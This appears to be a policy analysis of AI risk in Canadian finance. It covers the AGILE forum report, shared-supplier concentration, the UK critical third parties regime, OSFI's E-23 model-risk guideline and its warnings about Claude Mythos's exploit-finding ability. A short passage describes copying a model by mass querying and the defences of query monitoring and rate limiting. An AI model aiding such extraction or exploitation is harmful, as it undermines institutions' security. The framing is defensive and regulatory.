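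They recommend three protections for the models themselves. In adversarial testing, staff try to make a model fail. Query monitoring looks for suspicious patterns in the questions people send a model, and rate limiting caps how many they can send. The last two make it harder to copy a model by asking it thousands of questions and training another on the answers.

Institutions would test riskier uses of AI in a controlled environment, a copy of the relevant systems with no connection to real accounts. In a regulatory sandbox, by contrast, a regulator lets a firm try a product under supervision, often with a limited number of real customers. Participants at the stability workshop said Canadian institutions had focused mainly on lower-risk uses and that a sandbox might help them test riskier ones.

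Even a perfect test result has limits. If a system makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An AI adviser that handles 3,000 test cases without a serious error could still have a serious error rate of up to about 0.1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of test cases. At a million cases a year, a 0.1% rate would mean 1,000 serious errors. The test also leaves out criminals who study the system after its release and other institutions' agents that react to it. A bank should therefore start with a small number of customers and low transaction limits, even after a successful test.

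The sponsors list sandboxes among their immediate priorities, but they do not say who would run one, whether it would relax any rules, or who would compensate customers who lost money in it. They also want "outcome-based supervision", which presumably means judging institutions by results instead of prescribing methods. This suits fraud detection, where results appear within weeks, but it works less well for rare disasters, because a bank with weak controls can have good results for years through luck.

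### What counts as success

AGILE calls for clear measures of success "to gain executive support" for new AI projects. That is a strange reason to measure success, since a project may not deserve support. A bank would learn more if it also wrote down before launch which results would lead it to end the project.

Some banks now publish figures for the value they get from AI. TD reported $334 million for fiscal 2026, against a target of $200 million, according to PYMNTS's *TD Bank Delivers $234 Million in AI Value During Fiscal 2026* (2026), whose title gives the amount in US dollars. Chouiekh puts the total for the first nine months at $195 million. If TD measured both figures the same way, the last quarter added $139 million, more than twice the average of the first three quarters.

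Outsiders can't easily check such figures because the bank decides how much to credit to AI. Suppose mortgage advisers get an AI assistant and sell 10% more mortgages in a year when interest rates fall. Some of the increase would have happened without the assistant. The bank could find out how much by giving the assistant to half its branches, chosen at random, and comparing their sales with those of the other half.

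Banks' figures are also hard to compare with each other. RBC expects $700 million to $1 billion from AI by 2027. Balu and Nishant's *Canada's RBC bets on AI, keeps growth goals intact despite trade concerns* describes this figure as before tax, and PYMNTS's *RBC Expects to Gain Over $700 Million of Enterprise Value From AI* says it is after subtracting investments. A bank that didn't subtract its AI spending would look more successful for the same results.

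Only 12 of the 50 banks in Evident's index disclose actual or projected returns. Lloyds, a British bank, declined to publish a figure for 2030. Its chief executive said the figure would either be hard to support with evidence or look unambitious by 2030, according to Evident's *Bank Full Monty* (2026). Productivity gains for individual employees are more common than gains for whole companies. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but the effect on business results remained concentrated.

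Revenue is also a poor measure for tools meant to help customers. AGILE's sponsors want digital assistants that help people budget and save. RBC says its advisers will provide "offers" as well as insights and advice. An adviser that persuaded customers to take on more credit card debt could raise revenue while leaving them worse off, so a bank should also track their savings and debts.

### AI for regulators

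The sponsors want public bodies to adopt AI too. Supervisors could use it to look for early signs of market stress, analyse criminal networks, map which institutions depend on which suppliers, and follow the growth of AI agents outside regulated firms. Staff who use AI themselves should also be better at judging an institution's claims about it.

Using AI also carries risks for regulators. They hold sensitive data on many institutions, so a badly secured AI system could expose all of them. A false warning from a supervisor's model that a bank is unstable could also do real damage if it leaked. Analysts should check such warnings against the underlying data before anyone acts on them.

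### Training that keeps up

AGILE's advice on learning covers all employees as well as directors. Managers should know enough about AI to evaluate proposals. All staff should learn to recognise hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Employees who deal with customers should be able to explain decisions made with the help of AI.

The sponsors call one obstacle a "learning velocity" mismatch, meaning the technology changes faster than people can learn about it. If a bank took six months to write a course and a year to put all its employees through it, the last employees would be learning about tools that were 18 months old. The sponsors suggest short modules, which are quicker to replace. It also helps to teach habits that don't depend on a particular product, such as checking every figure in an AI-written memo against its source or calling back to confirm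 an unusual request.

Training can have mixed effects. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 53% of employees with AI training engaged critically with AI most or all of the time, compared with 40% of those without it. But 63% of the trained employees also reported complacent or inappropriate use, compared with 46% of the untrained.

These differences were small by the researchers' statistical measure, and the complacency figures include people who behaved this way only "rarely". The survey also can't show that training caused either result, because employees who already relied on AI may have been more likely to take a course. Still, an institution should not assume that people who finish a course will use AI more carefully. A bank, for example, could test its loan officers with planted errors.

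### Too few specialists

Canadian universities educate thousands of AI specialists a year, but OSFI and its co-sponsors say there are still too few, especially ones who know finance. Foreign technology companies can pay specialists much more than Canadian financial institutions do. The sponsors suggest that institutions design courses and do research with universities, train promising employees intensively, and recruit veterans who have technical skills and security clearances. Institutions could also offer study leave and access to powerful computers to keep the specialists they have.

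Large banks have a head start. RBC has run its own AI research institute, Borealis, since 2016 and has a training framework for the rest of its staff, according to RBC's *Preparing our workforce for a future with AI*. Scotiabank expects to spend nearly $6 billion on technology in fiscal 2027. It plans to put 10–15% of that into cybersecurity, or about $600 million to $900 million, which is more than a small insurer could spend.

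The sponsors propose a formal consortium in which institutions would share training materials, case studies and lessons learned. The consortium would help small institutions most. If a course costs $500,000 to develop, a bank with 50,000 employees pays $10 per employee, while an insurer with 100 employees pays $5,000 per employee. Fifty such insurers sharing the course would pay $100 per employee.

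Large banks would have less reason to join, since they would contribute most of the material and help smaller competitors. The sponsors do not say who would fund or run the consortium. The Global Risk Institute would be an obvious candidate because it already trains staff from institutions and regulators.

Shared courses would not give a small institution its own specialists. Regulators have a similar problem because they can't match private salaries either. A sandbox would add to their work, since someone at the regulator has to understand each experiment well enough to know when to stop it. Regulators could borrow experts from banks, but those experts might be judging their employer's products or its competitors'. Universities would be a better source, provided the academics disclosed any industry funding.

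Small institutions can buy AI from a supplier instead of building it, but they still need at least one person who can tell, without relying on the supplier, whether the product works.

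## Ecosystem resiliency: shared AI suppliers and crisis response

Many institutions buy AI from the same few companies instead of building it. If one of those companies fails, many institutions can lose a service at once, however carefully each runs its own systems. The advice under AGILE's Ecosystem Resiliency heading mostly concerns such shared weaknesses, apart from the parts on digital identity and threat information.

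In their report on the 2023 questionnaire, OSFI and FCAC noted that many of the institutions planning to invest in AI relied on third-party providers. A later survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found third-party AI in 53% of British firms' "high-materiality" systems, roughly the ones that matter most to a firm (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

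### How one failure spreads

An AI product usually reaches an institution through several layers of suppliers.

| Layer | What it provides | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that run AI models | A shortage or export ban limits the computing power anyone can buy |
| Cloud | Rented computers and storage | A fault takes every system in a data centre offline |
| Foundation model | A general model that other companies build on | An outage, a security breach or an update that changes its answers |
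| Software vendor | A product for one job, such as processing claims | A bug, a cyberattack or a bankruptcy |
| Institution | Services to customers | Late claims, blocked payments or wrong decisions |

Suppose 12 insurers buy claims software from four vendors, three insurers per vendor. Three of the vendors build on the same foundation model, and all four rent computers from the same cloud company. If one vendor fails, three insurers stop processing claims. If the model fails, nine do, and if the cloud company fails, all 12 do. Each insurer has a contract only with its own vendor, so the market looks competitive to them.

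A backup vendor helps much less if it shares a supplier with the main one. Say each vendor has a chance v of failing on its own on a given day, and each cloud company has a chance c. The chance that both vendors are down is

(c + (1 − c)v)² with separate clouds

c + (1 − c)v² with a shared cloud

If a vendor's own systems fail on 1% of days and its cloud fails on 0.5%, an insurer with one vendor loses service on about 1.5% of days. Adding a backup vendor on a separate cloud cuts this to about 0.022%. If the backup uses the same cloud, the figure is 0.51%, about 23 times as high as with separate clouds.

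Institutions are likely to overlap in their choice of foundation models. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Danielsson (2026) expects most public and private institutions to end up using the same few models. OSFI reports that participants in the stability workshop said models trained on similar data are more likely to fail in similar ways.

A model can also fail without going offline. If a developer's update makes a model worse at spotting forged invoices, all nine insurers will keep paying claims and nobody will get an error message. The insurers may not notice for weeks, and each will probably look for the cause in its own systems first.

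### The CrowdStrike outage

AGILE's sponsors illustrate the danger with the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, an accident that involved neither AI nor an attacker. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already installed it kept crashing, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

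The update affected only a small share of machines, but CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations that used its software on computers they depended on. The software also had deep access to those computers and installed this kind of update automatically. An AI agent with broad access to a bank's systems, running on a model that its developer updates remotely, would have much the same weaknesses.

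According to OSFI and its co-sponsors, the outage cost the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, an estimated US$5.4 billion. The figure matches an estimate of direct losses that Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, published within a week of the event. Because the Fortune 500 includes only the largest American companies, the estimate leaves out Canadian banks, as well as governments and small businesses everywhere. The worldwide cost was therefore probably higher, but the estimate can't be used to judge how much Canadian finance lost.

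It also measures cost, not danger to the financial system. No bank collapsed because of the outage, but a longer one, or one during a market panic, could be much more serious.

### Why an institution can't solve this alone

In the security workshop's poll, 56% of participants put vetting outside vendors among their top three hurdles. A bank can ask a vendor about its controls, but the vendor may not know how the developer trained the underlying model or what data it used. Access to the model doesn't solve the problem. According to OSFI, participants noted that even fully open-source models can have billions of learned parameters that are extremely hard to interpret.

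A bank that dislikes a supplier's answers has few alternatives. It may have stored its data in one cloud company's format, written its instructions for one model and spent months testing the result. Switching would mean repeating much of that work. Suppliers know this, and AGILE's sponsors concede that even Canada's largest institutions may have little influence over contract terms or how quickly a supplier fixes a fault. Smaller institutions have even less influence and often depend more on outside vendors.

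Many of the suppliers are also abroad and outside the reach of financial regulators. A foreign court or government could demand data from them or restrict their services, regardless of their contracts with Canadian banks.

Regulators could order institutions to diversify, but workshop participants generally wanted the choice of supplier left to the market. Their position has some merit. Suppose ten banks are split evenly between two model developers. If one developer fails, five banks lose their AI. If a rule makes every bank divide its work between both developers, the same failure affects all ten, though each loses only half its AI. The rule therefore reduces the harm if banks can run on half their systems, but increases it otherwise.

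### What the voluntary remedies can do

AGILE's sponsors want institutions to keep their checks on suppliers up to date and to enforce them. OSFI's Guideline B-10 already covers much of this. The sponsors also want institutions to map their suppliers' suppliers, which is the only way an insurer in the example could learn that its backup runs on the same cloud.

Each map shows only one insurer's chain of suppliers, so someone has to combine all 12 to see that they all depend on the same cloud company. A supervisor is better placed to do that than a competitor. The combined map would need strong protection because it would also show attackers which company to target.

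Exit plans have a similar problem. Imagine two model developers that each serve 50 institutions and have 20% spare capacity. Any one institution can credibly plan to switch if its developer fails, but if all 50 try on the same day, the other developer has room for only ten. The sponsors are right to recommend tests that assume several providers fail together, and those tests should also assume that other institutions are trying to switch at the same time. An institution that plans to return to manual work needs to check that it still employs enough people who know how to do it.

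Participants in the security workshop suggested standard contract wording, including audit rights, that institutions of every size could use. This would help small institutions most, since they would no longer have to negotiate each clause themselves. One useful clause would require developers to give notice before changing a model and to keep the old version available while customers test the new one. A large supplier could refuse these terms unless enough institutions insisted on them.

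The sponsors also propose uniform disclosure about data and models, and certification of suppliers against ISO (International Organization for Standardization) or other outside benchmarks. Institutions could then choose from a shared inventory of approved providers, and one good audit could replace hundreds of overlapping questionnaires. But a periodic audit would be unlikely to catch a single bad update like CrowdStrike's. A short list of approved providers could also increase concentration, because cautious institutions would all buy from it and small suppliers might not be able to afford certification.

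### Legislation or "oversight"?

At the October 2025 stability workshop, the hosts asked what would most strengthen resilience against third-party risks. Participants could pick two answers.

| Action | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Legislation on AI service providers | 52% |
| Common testing and certification | 44% |
| Enhanced disclosure requirements | 33% |
| Shifting AI models to alternative suppliers | 27% |
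| Mandatory incident reporting | 4% |

Legislation and certification were only about four people apart, and some participants may have chosen both. The low score for incident reporting shows only that hardly anyone put it in their top two. OSFI already requires institutions to report serious technology incidents, so participants may have seen less to gain from this option. Support for acting on suppliers also depended on the question asked. When the hosts asked about policy and oversight more generally, 28% chose third-party oversight, behind the 35% who chose governance of AI models and agents.

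The interim report on that workshop recommends broadening Canadian regulatory authority over critical third parties. Participants urged the authorities to explore bringing such suppliers into Canada's regulatory regime, possibly by designating some AI infrastructure as "systemically important".

The final report, five months later, is milder. Its four recommendations under the heading "common standards and oversight for critical third parties" cover contract standards, disclosure, visibility into supply chains, and certification, but none mentions legislation or new powers. Several begin with verbs such as "require" and "set" without saying who would impose the requirements. Under current law, institutions would mostly have to do so through their contracts, and participants wanted a law because institutions are in a weak bargaining position.

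AGILE's implementation priorities also leave out shared oversight of suppliers. Suppliers appear only under Guardrails, as something for each institution to check. The sponsors do not explain the change. The Department of Finance's role may be relevant, since it signed the final report and would have to prepare any such law.

### The UK model

Participants named the UK's critical third parties regime as one model. It rests on a 2023 law that lets the Treasury designate a supplier whose failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The Treasury generally acts on the advice of the Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers. HM Treasury (2024) expected each case to take around six months. The Treasury can also designate a supplier without their advice or reverse a designation, according to the Bank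 of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*.

A designated supplier must follow six fundamental rules, similar to the high-level principles for financial firms (Pinsent Masons, *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*). It must also file annual self-assessments (Linklaters, *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*, 2026), test its response to disruptive scenarios, and report incidents in phases (Thomas, *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). The three regulators can gather information, assess the supplier's resilience, and make and enforce rules for it (HM Treasury, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*).

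When the Canadian workshop met, the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers, so the regime participants recommended had not been applied to anyone. The first four designations, which covered companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, took effect on 13 July 2026, about three years after the law passed. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

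None of the nine is a dedicated AI developer. The FCA has said that AI providers could be designated if they became critical to the sector, Pinsent Masons reported. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). Of these two groups, the government had designated only cloud providers by early December. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models through their clouds, but oversight covers only services that are systemic for UK finance, so it may not include those models.

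Designating a supplier as critical does not relieve financial firms of responsibility for it. In the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the regulators stress that firms must still do their own due diligence and contingency planning. This requirement responds to a common worry that banks would stop checking a supplier once the government was watching it, though banks may still check less carefully than before.

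### Who pays, and whose law applies

Regulators need money to pay the specialists who examine cloud companies. The UK began oversight before deciding how to fund it. In November 2026, its regulators asked for views on how to recover the cost, with responses due by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

A flat fee takes a larger share of revenue from small suppliers than from large ones. If oversight of nine suppliers costs £9 million a year, each would pay £1 million. That is 5% of revenue for a supplier that earns £20 million from the services in question, but only 0.1% for one that earns £1 billion. A fee based on revenue avoids this, which is presumably one reason the regulators have asked suppliers for data on their income. Under either type of fee, suppliers with strong bargaining power can pass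 the cost on to banks.

Financial News reports that in an earlier consultation, suppliers wanted to limit their compliance costs, while financial firms wanted suppliers to be more accountable and share more information. The same split would be likely in Canada.

Jurisdiction is a harder objection, but the British designations show that foreign suppliers can be designated. The nine include Microsoft's Irish company, Amazon's Luxembourg company and BlackRock's American one. Enforcement is more difficult, because a supervisor's strongest threat against a foreign supplier is to stop local institutions from using it, and that threat is least believable when those institutions can't manage without the supplier. Canada would have less leverage than the UK or the EU because its market is smaller.

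Suppliers also complain about answering to several countries. Bloomberg's European director said that "a coherent global approach will be key". In January 2026 the UK regulators and their EU counterparts signed an agreement to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Canada could seek a similar agreement and use foreign assessments where they apply, but it couldn't rely on them entirely, because British oversight covers only the services that suppliers provide to British firms.

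In Canada, provinces regulate most credit unions, which use many of the same suppliers as banks. A federal supervisor that found a weakness at a cloud company would need permission to tell its provincial counterparts about it.

### GRI's proposals and Ottawa's response

The Global Risk Institute (GRI), the non-profit co-host, signed the March 2026 report and has since gone further in a follow-up paper, which it was citing by that June. *Strategic Actions for AI-Enabled Financial System Resilience* builds on the report by turning AGILE into seven proposals for the next three to five years. The proposal on suppliers would designate critical AI providers as essential financial infrastructure.

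The other six are a digital identity system with cryptographic verification, universal AI literacy, a national programme for AI innovation and defence, faster regulatory approval in "innovation zones", real-time coordination against financial crime, and special oversight of AI agents. GRI presents all seven as based on international best practice and credits the EU and UK for the one on suppliers. Both can designate AI developers, but neither had designated a dedicated AI developer by early December 2026. Business Quarter reports that the 19 suppliers on the EU's list do not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

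On 4 June 2026, the federal government published a national AI strategy, *AI for All*, with about $2.3 billion in funding. In its briefing *Advancing AI for All* (2026), the Global Risk Institute (GRI) compared the strategy with the seven proposals and judged that it fully addressed only the one on AI literacy. GRI called the proposal on suppliers "partially addressed" because the strategy pays for Canadian computing infrastructure and aims to reduce dependence on foreign providers.

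Canadian data centres would reduce the risk that a foreign government cuts off a service, but a Canadian cloud company can also have an outage, and no financial supervisor would have the right to inspect the company. GRI says the natural next step would be to explicitly designate critical cloud and AI providers and oversee them.

Canada had apparently not taken that step by early December 2026. Parliament of Canada's bill, the *Budget 2026 Implementation Act, No. 1*, would amend the laws on banks, insurers, payment companies and stablecoins. None of the first 27 division titles in the part containing these measures refers to critical technology suppliers. This is weak evidence, since a relevant clause could appear under another title, but a new regime of this size would normally have its own division.

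Parliament has also passed a cybersecurity law (Holland, 2026, *Cybersecurity legislation has passed*). As introduced in 2025, Bill C-8 required operators of vital systems, including banking systems, to manage the cyber risks from their suppliers. It left this duty with the operators, whose bargaining position is still weak. The minimum AI standards that OSFI was considering in October 2026 would likewise apply to banks (Chouiekh, 2026, *Canada’s banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks*). That month, OSFI also warned that frontier AI can amplify third-party risk (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system*).

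### Who takes charge in a crisis

Crisis plans can be improved without waiting for a law on suppliers. AGILE's sponsors call Canada's existing arrangements a "solid foundation" but say that information and mandates are split between agencies, that institutions' continuity plans may not cover the failure of an AI model, and that attacks using AI could move faster than current procedures can handle. Outages at CrowdStrike and Amazon's cloud business also showed that what organisations could do in practice differed from their written plans.

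Suppose several banks screen payments for fraud with the same foundation model, and it stops working at 9 a.m. on a payday. Each bank can release payments unchecked or hold them until the model returns. If one bank holds its payments, wages from employers that bank there don't reach workers at the other banks. If all the banks release their payments, criminals who hear about the outage can get fraudulent payments through. The banks need to agree on a response within an hour or so, and several public bodies each have part of the information or authority.

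| Question | Who could answer it |
|---|---|
| Do the banks' problems have the same cause? | OSFI, from the banks' incident reports |
| Can payments settle late? | Payments Canada, which runs the main payment systems, and the Bank of Canada, which oversees them |
| Is it an attack? | The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |
| What should customers be told? | The banks and FCAC |
| When will the model be back? | The developer, which may have no duty to tell any of them |

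The sponsors recommend clearer roles and better playbooks for incidents at critical suppliers, but do not assign those roles. Participants in the stability workshop wanted the plans to specify who has authority to make decisions. They suggested a national AI coordination group, a disaster recovery playbook, or a framework covering only the financial system.

A new group may be unnecessary. In June 2019 the Bank of Canada announced the Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group, which it leads. Authorities, large banks and payment operators use the group to coordinate their response to system-wide operational incidents. Extending its work to AI failures would be quicker than setting up a new group, provided that smaller institutions and the main AI suppliers could also take part.

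Any playbook needs practice, and the IMF's *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026) recommends system-wide exercises that include AI-enabled scenarios. The payday example would be a useful scenario, especially if the organisers added falling markets and a false rumour that one of the banks was insolvent. Danielsson argues that the state of the financial system matters more than the size of the shock, because an outage that banks could handle on a calm day can become systemic during a liquidity crisis. A second exercise could have the model give subtly wrong answers, to test how many banks notice and who has the authority to tell the rest to switch it off.

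AGILE also recommends AI tools that would show supervisors outages as they happen. If those tools ran on the same cloud or model as the banks' systems, they could stop working during the outages they were meant to track. Supervisors should host them separately and keep a paper list of phone numbers.

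## What OSFI expects of institutions: guidelines, bulletins and a possible safety code

AGILE is voluntary, but OSFI also publishes documents that an institution cannot safely ignore. They differ in how much force they have.

| Instrument | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Bank Act | Binding, with penalties for some violations |
| Guideline | E-23, on model risk | OSFI expects institutions to meet it, and its supervisors check |
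| Technology risk bulletin | Two bulletins on AI from April and July 2026 | Sound practices that institutions can apply "at their discretion" |
| Forum report | AGILE | None |

The phrase about discretion comes from *Technology Risk Bulletin*, the OSFI web page that introduces the series. OSFI also says there that the bulletins "are not regulatory expectations".

### When an institution falls short of a guideline

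A guideline is not a law, so OSFI can't fine a bank just for failing to follow one. Supervisors normally begin by telling management what is wrong and asking for a plan to fix it. If the problem is serious, OSFI can rate the institution as riskier, watch it more closely and make it hold more capital. It can also sign a formal agreement with the institution or order it to stop an unsafe practice. Breaking either is a violation that OSFI can penalize. In extreme cases, OSFI can take control of the institution.

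Suppose 40 AI agents at a bank share one administrator password. A supervisor objects and gives the bank six months to fix this. If the bank does nothing, OSFI could order it to give each agent its own login, and could penalise the bank if it disobeyed the order.

OSFI changed how it calculates these penalties in September 2025. According to *OSFI's Q3 Quarterly Release* (2025) from BLG, a law firm that advises banks, the new method reflects a "high appetite for early intervention", although the statutory criteria stayed the same.

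Outsiders can't easily judge how hard OSFI presses institutions on AI, because federal regulations forbid institutions from disclosing their supervisory ratings. A bank could spend a year repairing weak AI controls under OSFI's supervision without its customers finding out.

### Technology, suppliers and disruptions

Three of OSFI's guidelines cover most of the ways an AI system can fail or be attacked. OSFI explains how they apply to AI in its two bulletins, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

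| Guideline | Subject | Example of an AI problem |
|---|---|---|
| B-13 | Technology and cyber risk | Attackers use AI to exploit a software flaw before the bank fixes it |
| B-10 | Third-party risk | A supplier starts using AI in its service without telling the bank |
| E-21 | Operational risk and resilience | An AI outage stops a critical operation, and staff need a manual fallback |

A single incident can involve all three guidelines. In the earlier example of a fraud-screening model that fails on a payday, B-10 concerns whether the bank knew which developer its vendor relied on, E-21 whether the bank can keep paying wages in the meantime, and B-13 how it restores the system.

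OSFI issued Guideline B-13 in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The guideline's principles are general enough that OSFI could apply them to AI agents in 2026 without rewriting them.

### What counts as a model under E-23

The fourth guideline, OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), deals with AI more directly. It covers model risk, which OSFI defines as the risk of financial harm from how an institution designs, builds, deploys or uses a model. OSFI published the guideline on 11 September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027.

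The 2017 version applied only to banks and other deposit-taking institutions. The new one also covers insurers and the Canadian branches of foreign banks and insurers. OSFI left out pension plans, which the draft would have included, because its mandate for them is different and they have other guidance on risk.

E-23 defines a model as an application of theory, judgement or statistics, including AI, that processes input data to generate results. Its three parts are the input data, the processing that finds relationships in the data, and the results, in a form that staff can use. A formula that predicts mortgage defaults and a chatbot that summarises documents are both models.

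Institutions asked OSFI to narrow this definition. In its letter accompanying *Guideline E-23*, OSFI replied that it had left the definition "intentionally broad". Institutions must identify all their models, but they have to apply the full set of controls only to those with more than negligible risk.

### Risk ratings

The amount of work E-23 requires therefore depends mostly on how the institution rates each model. Ratings have to reflect measurable factors, such as the size of the loan portfolio a model covers, and qualitative ones, such as its complexity, its autonomy, the reliability of its data and its effect on customers. The same AI model can get different ratings for different jobs. A bank might rate four uses of one language model like this:

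| Use | What could go wrong | Possible rating |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising internal meetings | A summary leaves out a decision, and someone who attended corrects it | Negligible |
| Drafting replies to complaints | A customer gets wrong information about their rights | Medium |
| Recommending loan decisions | The bank refuses good borrowers or accepts bad ones, thousands of times | High |
| Moving the bank's own cash between accounts | The bank can't make a payment on time | High |

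The rating determines how often and how thoroughly the bank must review the model, how much documentation the model needs, and how senior the person who approves it must be. OSFI expects banks to review ratings regularly and whenever something important changes, such as the model's use or data.

Banks have to base these decisions on inherent risk, the risk before controls. In the earlier example, Nadia's bank refused her a car loan after a loan officer agreed with a model's score. Because the model only makes recommendations, the bank could rate it lower for autonomy than a model that makes decisions. But it couldn't rate the model as low-risk on the grounds that loan officers catch its mistakes. This is sensible, because the officers may catch few of them.

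E-23 protects Nadia only indirectly. OSFI defines model risk in terms of losses to the institution, and wrongly refusing a car loan costs a large bank almost nothing. Her interests count because the factors include customer impact and regulatory risk, and because OSFI warns that biased data can lead to unfair results that damage a bank's reputation. A bank could fully comply with E-23 and still give her a poor explanation of the refusal.

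### From design to retirement

E-23's requirements continue for as long as an institution uses a model. For a new loan model, a bank would go through these stages:

- **Design:** The model's owner writes down what it is for and how staff will use its results. The data has to be accurate, representative, up to date and traceable to its source. The developers document the model's assumptions and limits.
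- **Review:** People independent of the developers check that the model is sound and that its results can be explained well enough for its purpose.
- **Approval:** Someone with the right authority decides whether the bank may use it. They can approve a model with known weaknesses if other measures compensate for them or if there is a justification for using it anyway.
- **Deployment:** Staff test it in the real system and check that the live data is consistent with the data the developers used.
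- **Monitoring:** The bank tracks performance against set limits and has a plan for when the model fails or is unavailable.
- **Retirement:** The bank tells the people who rely on the model and keeps the old version for a time as a benchmark or fallback.

The traceability requirement might have helped Nadia, whose salary reached the model under the wrong label. OSFI expects more rigorous tracing for riskier models and more important data, and income is important to any loan decision.

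Models that keep learning after deployment are harder to fit into these stages. Institutions asked how they could approve changes to a model that never stops changing, and OSFI told them to set their own criteria for a material change. An institution should compare the model with the last approved version, because small changes can add up. Suppose a bank treats a change of two percentage points in its approval rate as material, and the model's rate rises by half a point a week. If the bank compares each week only with the one before, it will never find a material change, even though the rate will have risen five points in ten weeks.

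### Models from outside suppliers

Institutions asked for several concessions on models they buy, and OSFI refused most of them. They wanted a grace period to validate suppliers' updates after deployment. OSFI did not add one, but said institutions could have an exceptions policy that allows limited use of a model before validation is complete. Institutions also asked what to do about suppliers who won't share enough documentation, and OSFI answered that each institution has to make sure it gets adequate documents.

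A review of a supplier's model should also cover its inputs, including "feeder models", whose results the supplier's model uses. The software that mislabelled Nadia's pay would probably count as a feeder for her bank's loan model, so the bank would have to examine it even if its buyers considered it an accounting tool.

OSFI holds the bank responsible for information that only the supplier has. This seems harsh, but an exemption for uncooperative suppliers would reward them for keeping secrets, and institutions could avoid scrutiny by buying their riskiest models instead of building them. The common deadline of May 2027 may also help buyers. Hundreds of institutions will need similar documents by then, so suppliers have a reason to prepare one set for everyone.

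An institution can't inspect the training data of a general-purpose language model, but it can test the model on several thousand of its own past cases without the developer's help, and repeat the test after each update. OSFI wants institutions to have controls that show whether a supplier's product is "producing an appropriate response", and such a test would help.

### The warning about Claude Mythos

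In April 2026, a new AI model showed that institutions faced a danger E-23 wasn't designed to address, which was other people's use of AI models. Anthropic said its Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and gave selected companies access so they could look for flaws in their own products.

Canadian banks and public authorities met through the Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group on 10 April to discuss the model. OSFI said at the time that it did not plan short-term changes to its guidelines, according to The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026).

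OSFI instead emailed a bulletin on 29 April to the chief technology, information security and risk officers of banks, insurers and other institutions, according to GDN Online's version of a Reuters story. The email became public in July, after Reuters obtained it through an access-to-information request. In it, OSFI warned that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation" (quoted in Balu, 2026, *Canada Regulator Warns Banks About Cyber Risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos*).

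OSFI redacted parts of the email, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, pointed out that this left its recommendations partly hidden. The April bulletin is now on OSFI's website, but it is unclear when OSFI posted it. The bulletin advises institutions to install security updates faster, keep an inventory of important systems, divide networks into separate zones and test backups. None of this would help an attacker, so if the redacted passages match the bulletin, OSFI had little reason to hide them.

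OSFI published the second bulletin, on generative and agentic AI, on its website on 13 July, a few days after Reuters asked it about the email. The questions may have affected the timing, but the bulletin has six sections of detailed advice, so OSFI probably began writing it before Reuters asked. It is unclear whether institutions received this bulletin before the public did.

Some accounts confuse OSFI's April bulletin with ITSAP.10.050, a separate Canadian Centre for Cyber Security document on frontier AI. McCarthy Tétrault's *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector* credits ITSAP.10.050 to OSFI, but OSFI lists it as the Centre's work.

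### Why faster attacks change the arithmetic

Software companies release patches, which are updates that fix security flaws. Attackers can study a patch to learn what it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Suppose a bank installs patches every T days, and attackers need a days to turn a new patch into an attack. If patches come out at random times and a is less than T, the average time that the bank is open to attack is

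(T − a)² / 2T

days per flaw.

| Bank installs patches | Attackers need 20 days | Attackers need 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 1.7 days | 14 days |
| Every 7 days | 0 days | 2.6 days |

A monthly patching schedule that was fairly safe against slow attackers leaves a bank exposed to fast ones for two weeks per flaw. Banks that use the same software and similar schedules would also be vulnerable at the same time. In its April bulletin, OSFI warns of "near-simultaneous exploitation" of institutions that rely on periodic scans and fixed patch cycles.

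Patching weekly increases the risk of an outage, because any update can break something, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. If each round of updates has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage, a bank can expect one about every 17 years if it patches monthly and about every four years if it patches weekly. OSFI acknowledges this danger and recommends faster testing, along with backups and network zones that limit the damage from a bad update.

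Patches also don't help against zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. For those, a bank has to rely on restricting access and detecting intruders quickly. OSFI suggests using AI for detection, and warns that institutions that don't use AI could fall further behind attackers who do.

The bulletin is more demanding than its official status suggests. OSFI mostly writes that institutions "can consider" a measure, but on governance it writes "we expect" and cites principles from B-13 and E-21. Those guidelines already contained that expectation. A bank can reject a measure in the bulletin, but its supervisor may reasonably ask what it does instead.

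### What the July bulletin adds

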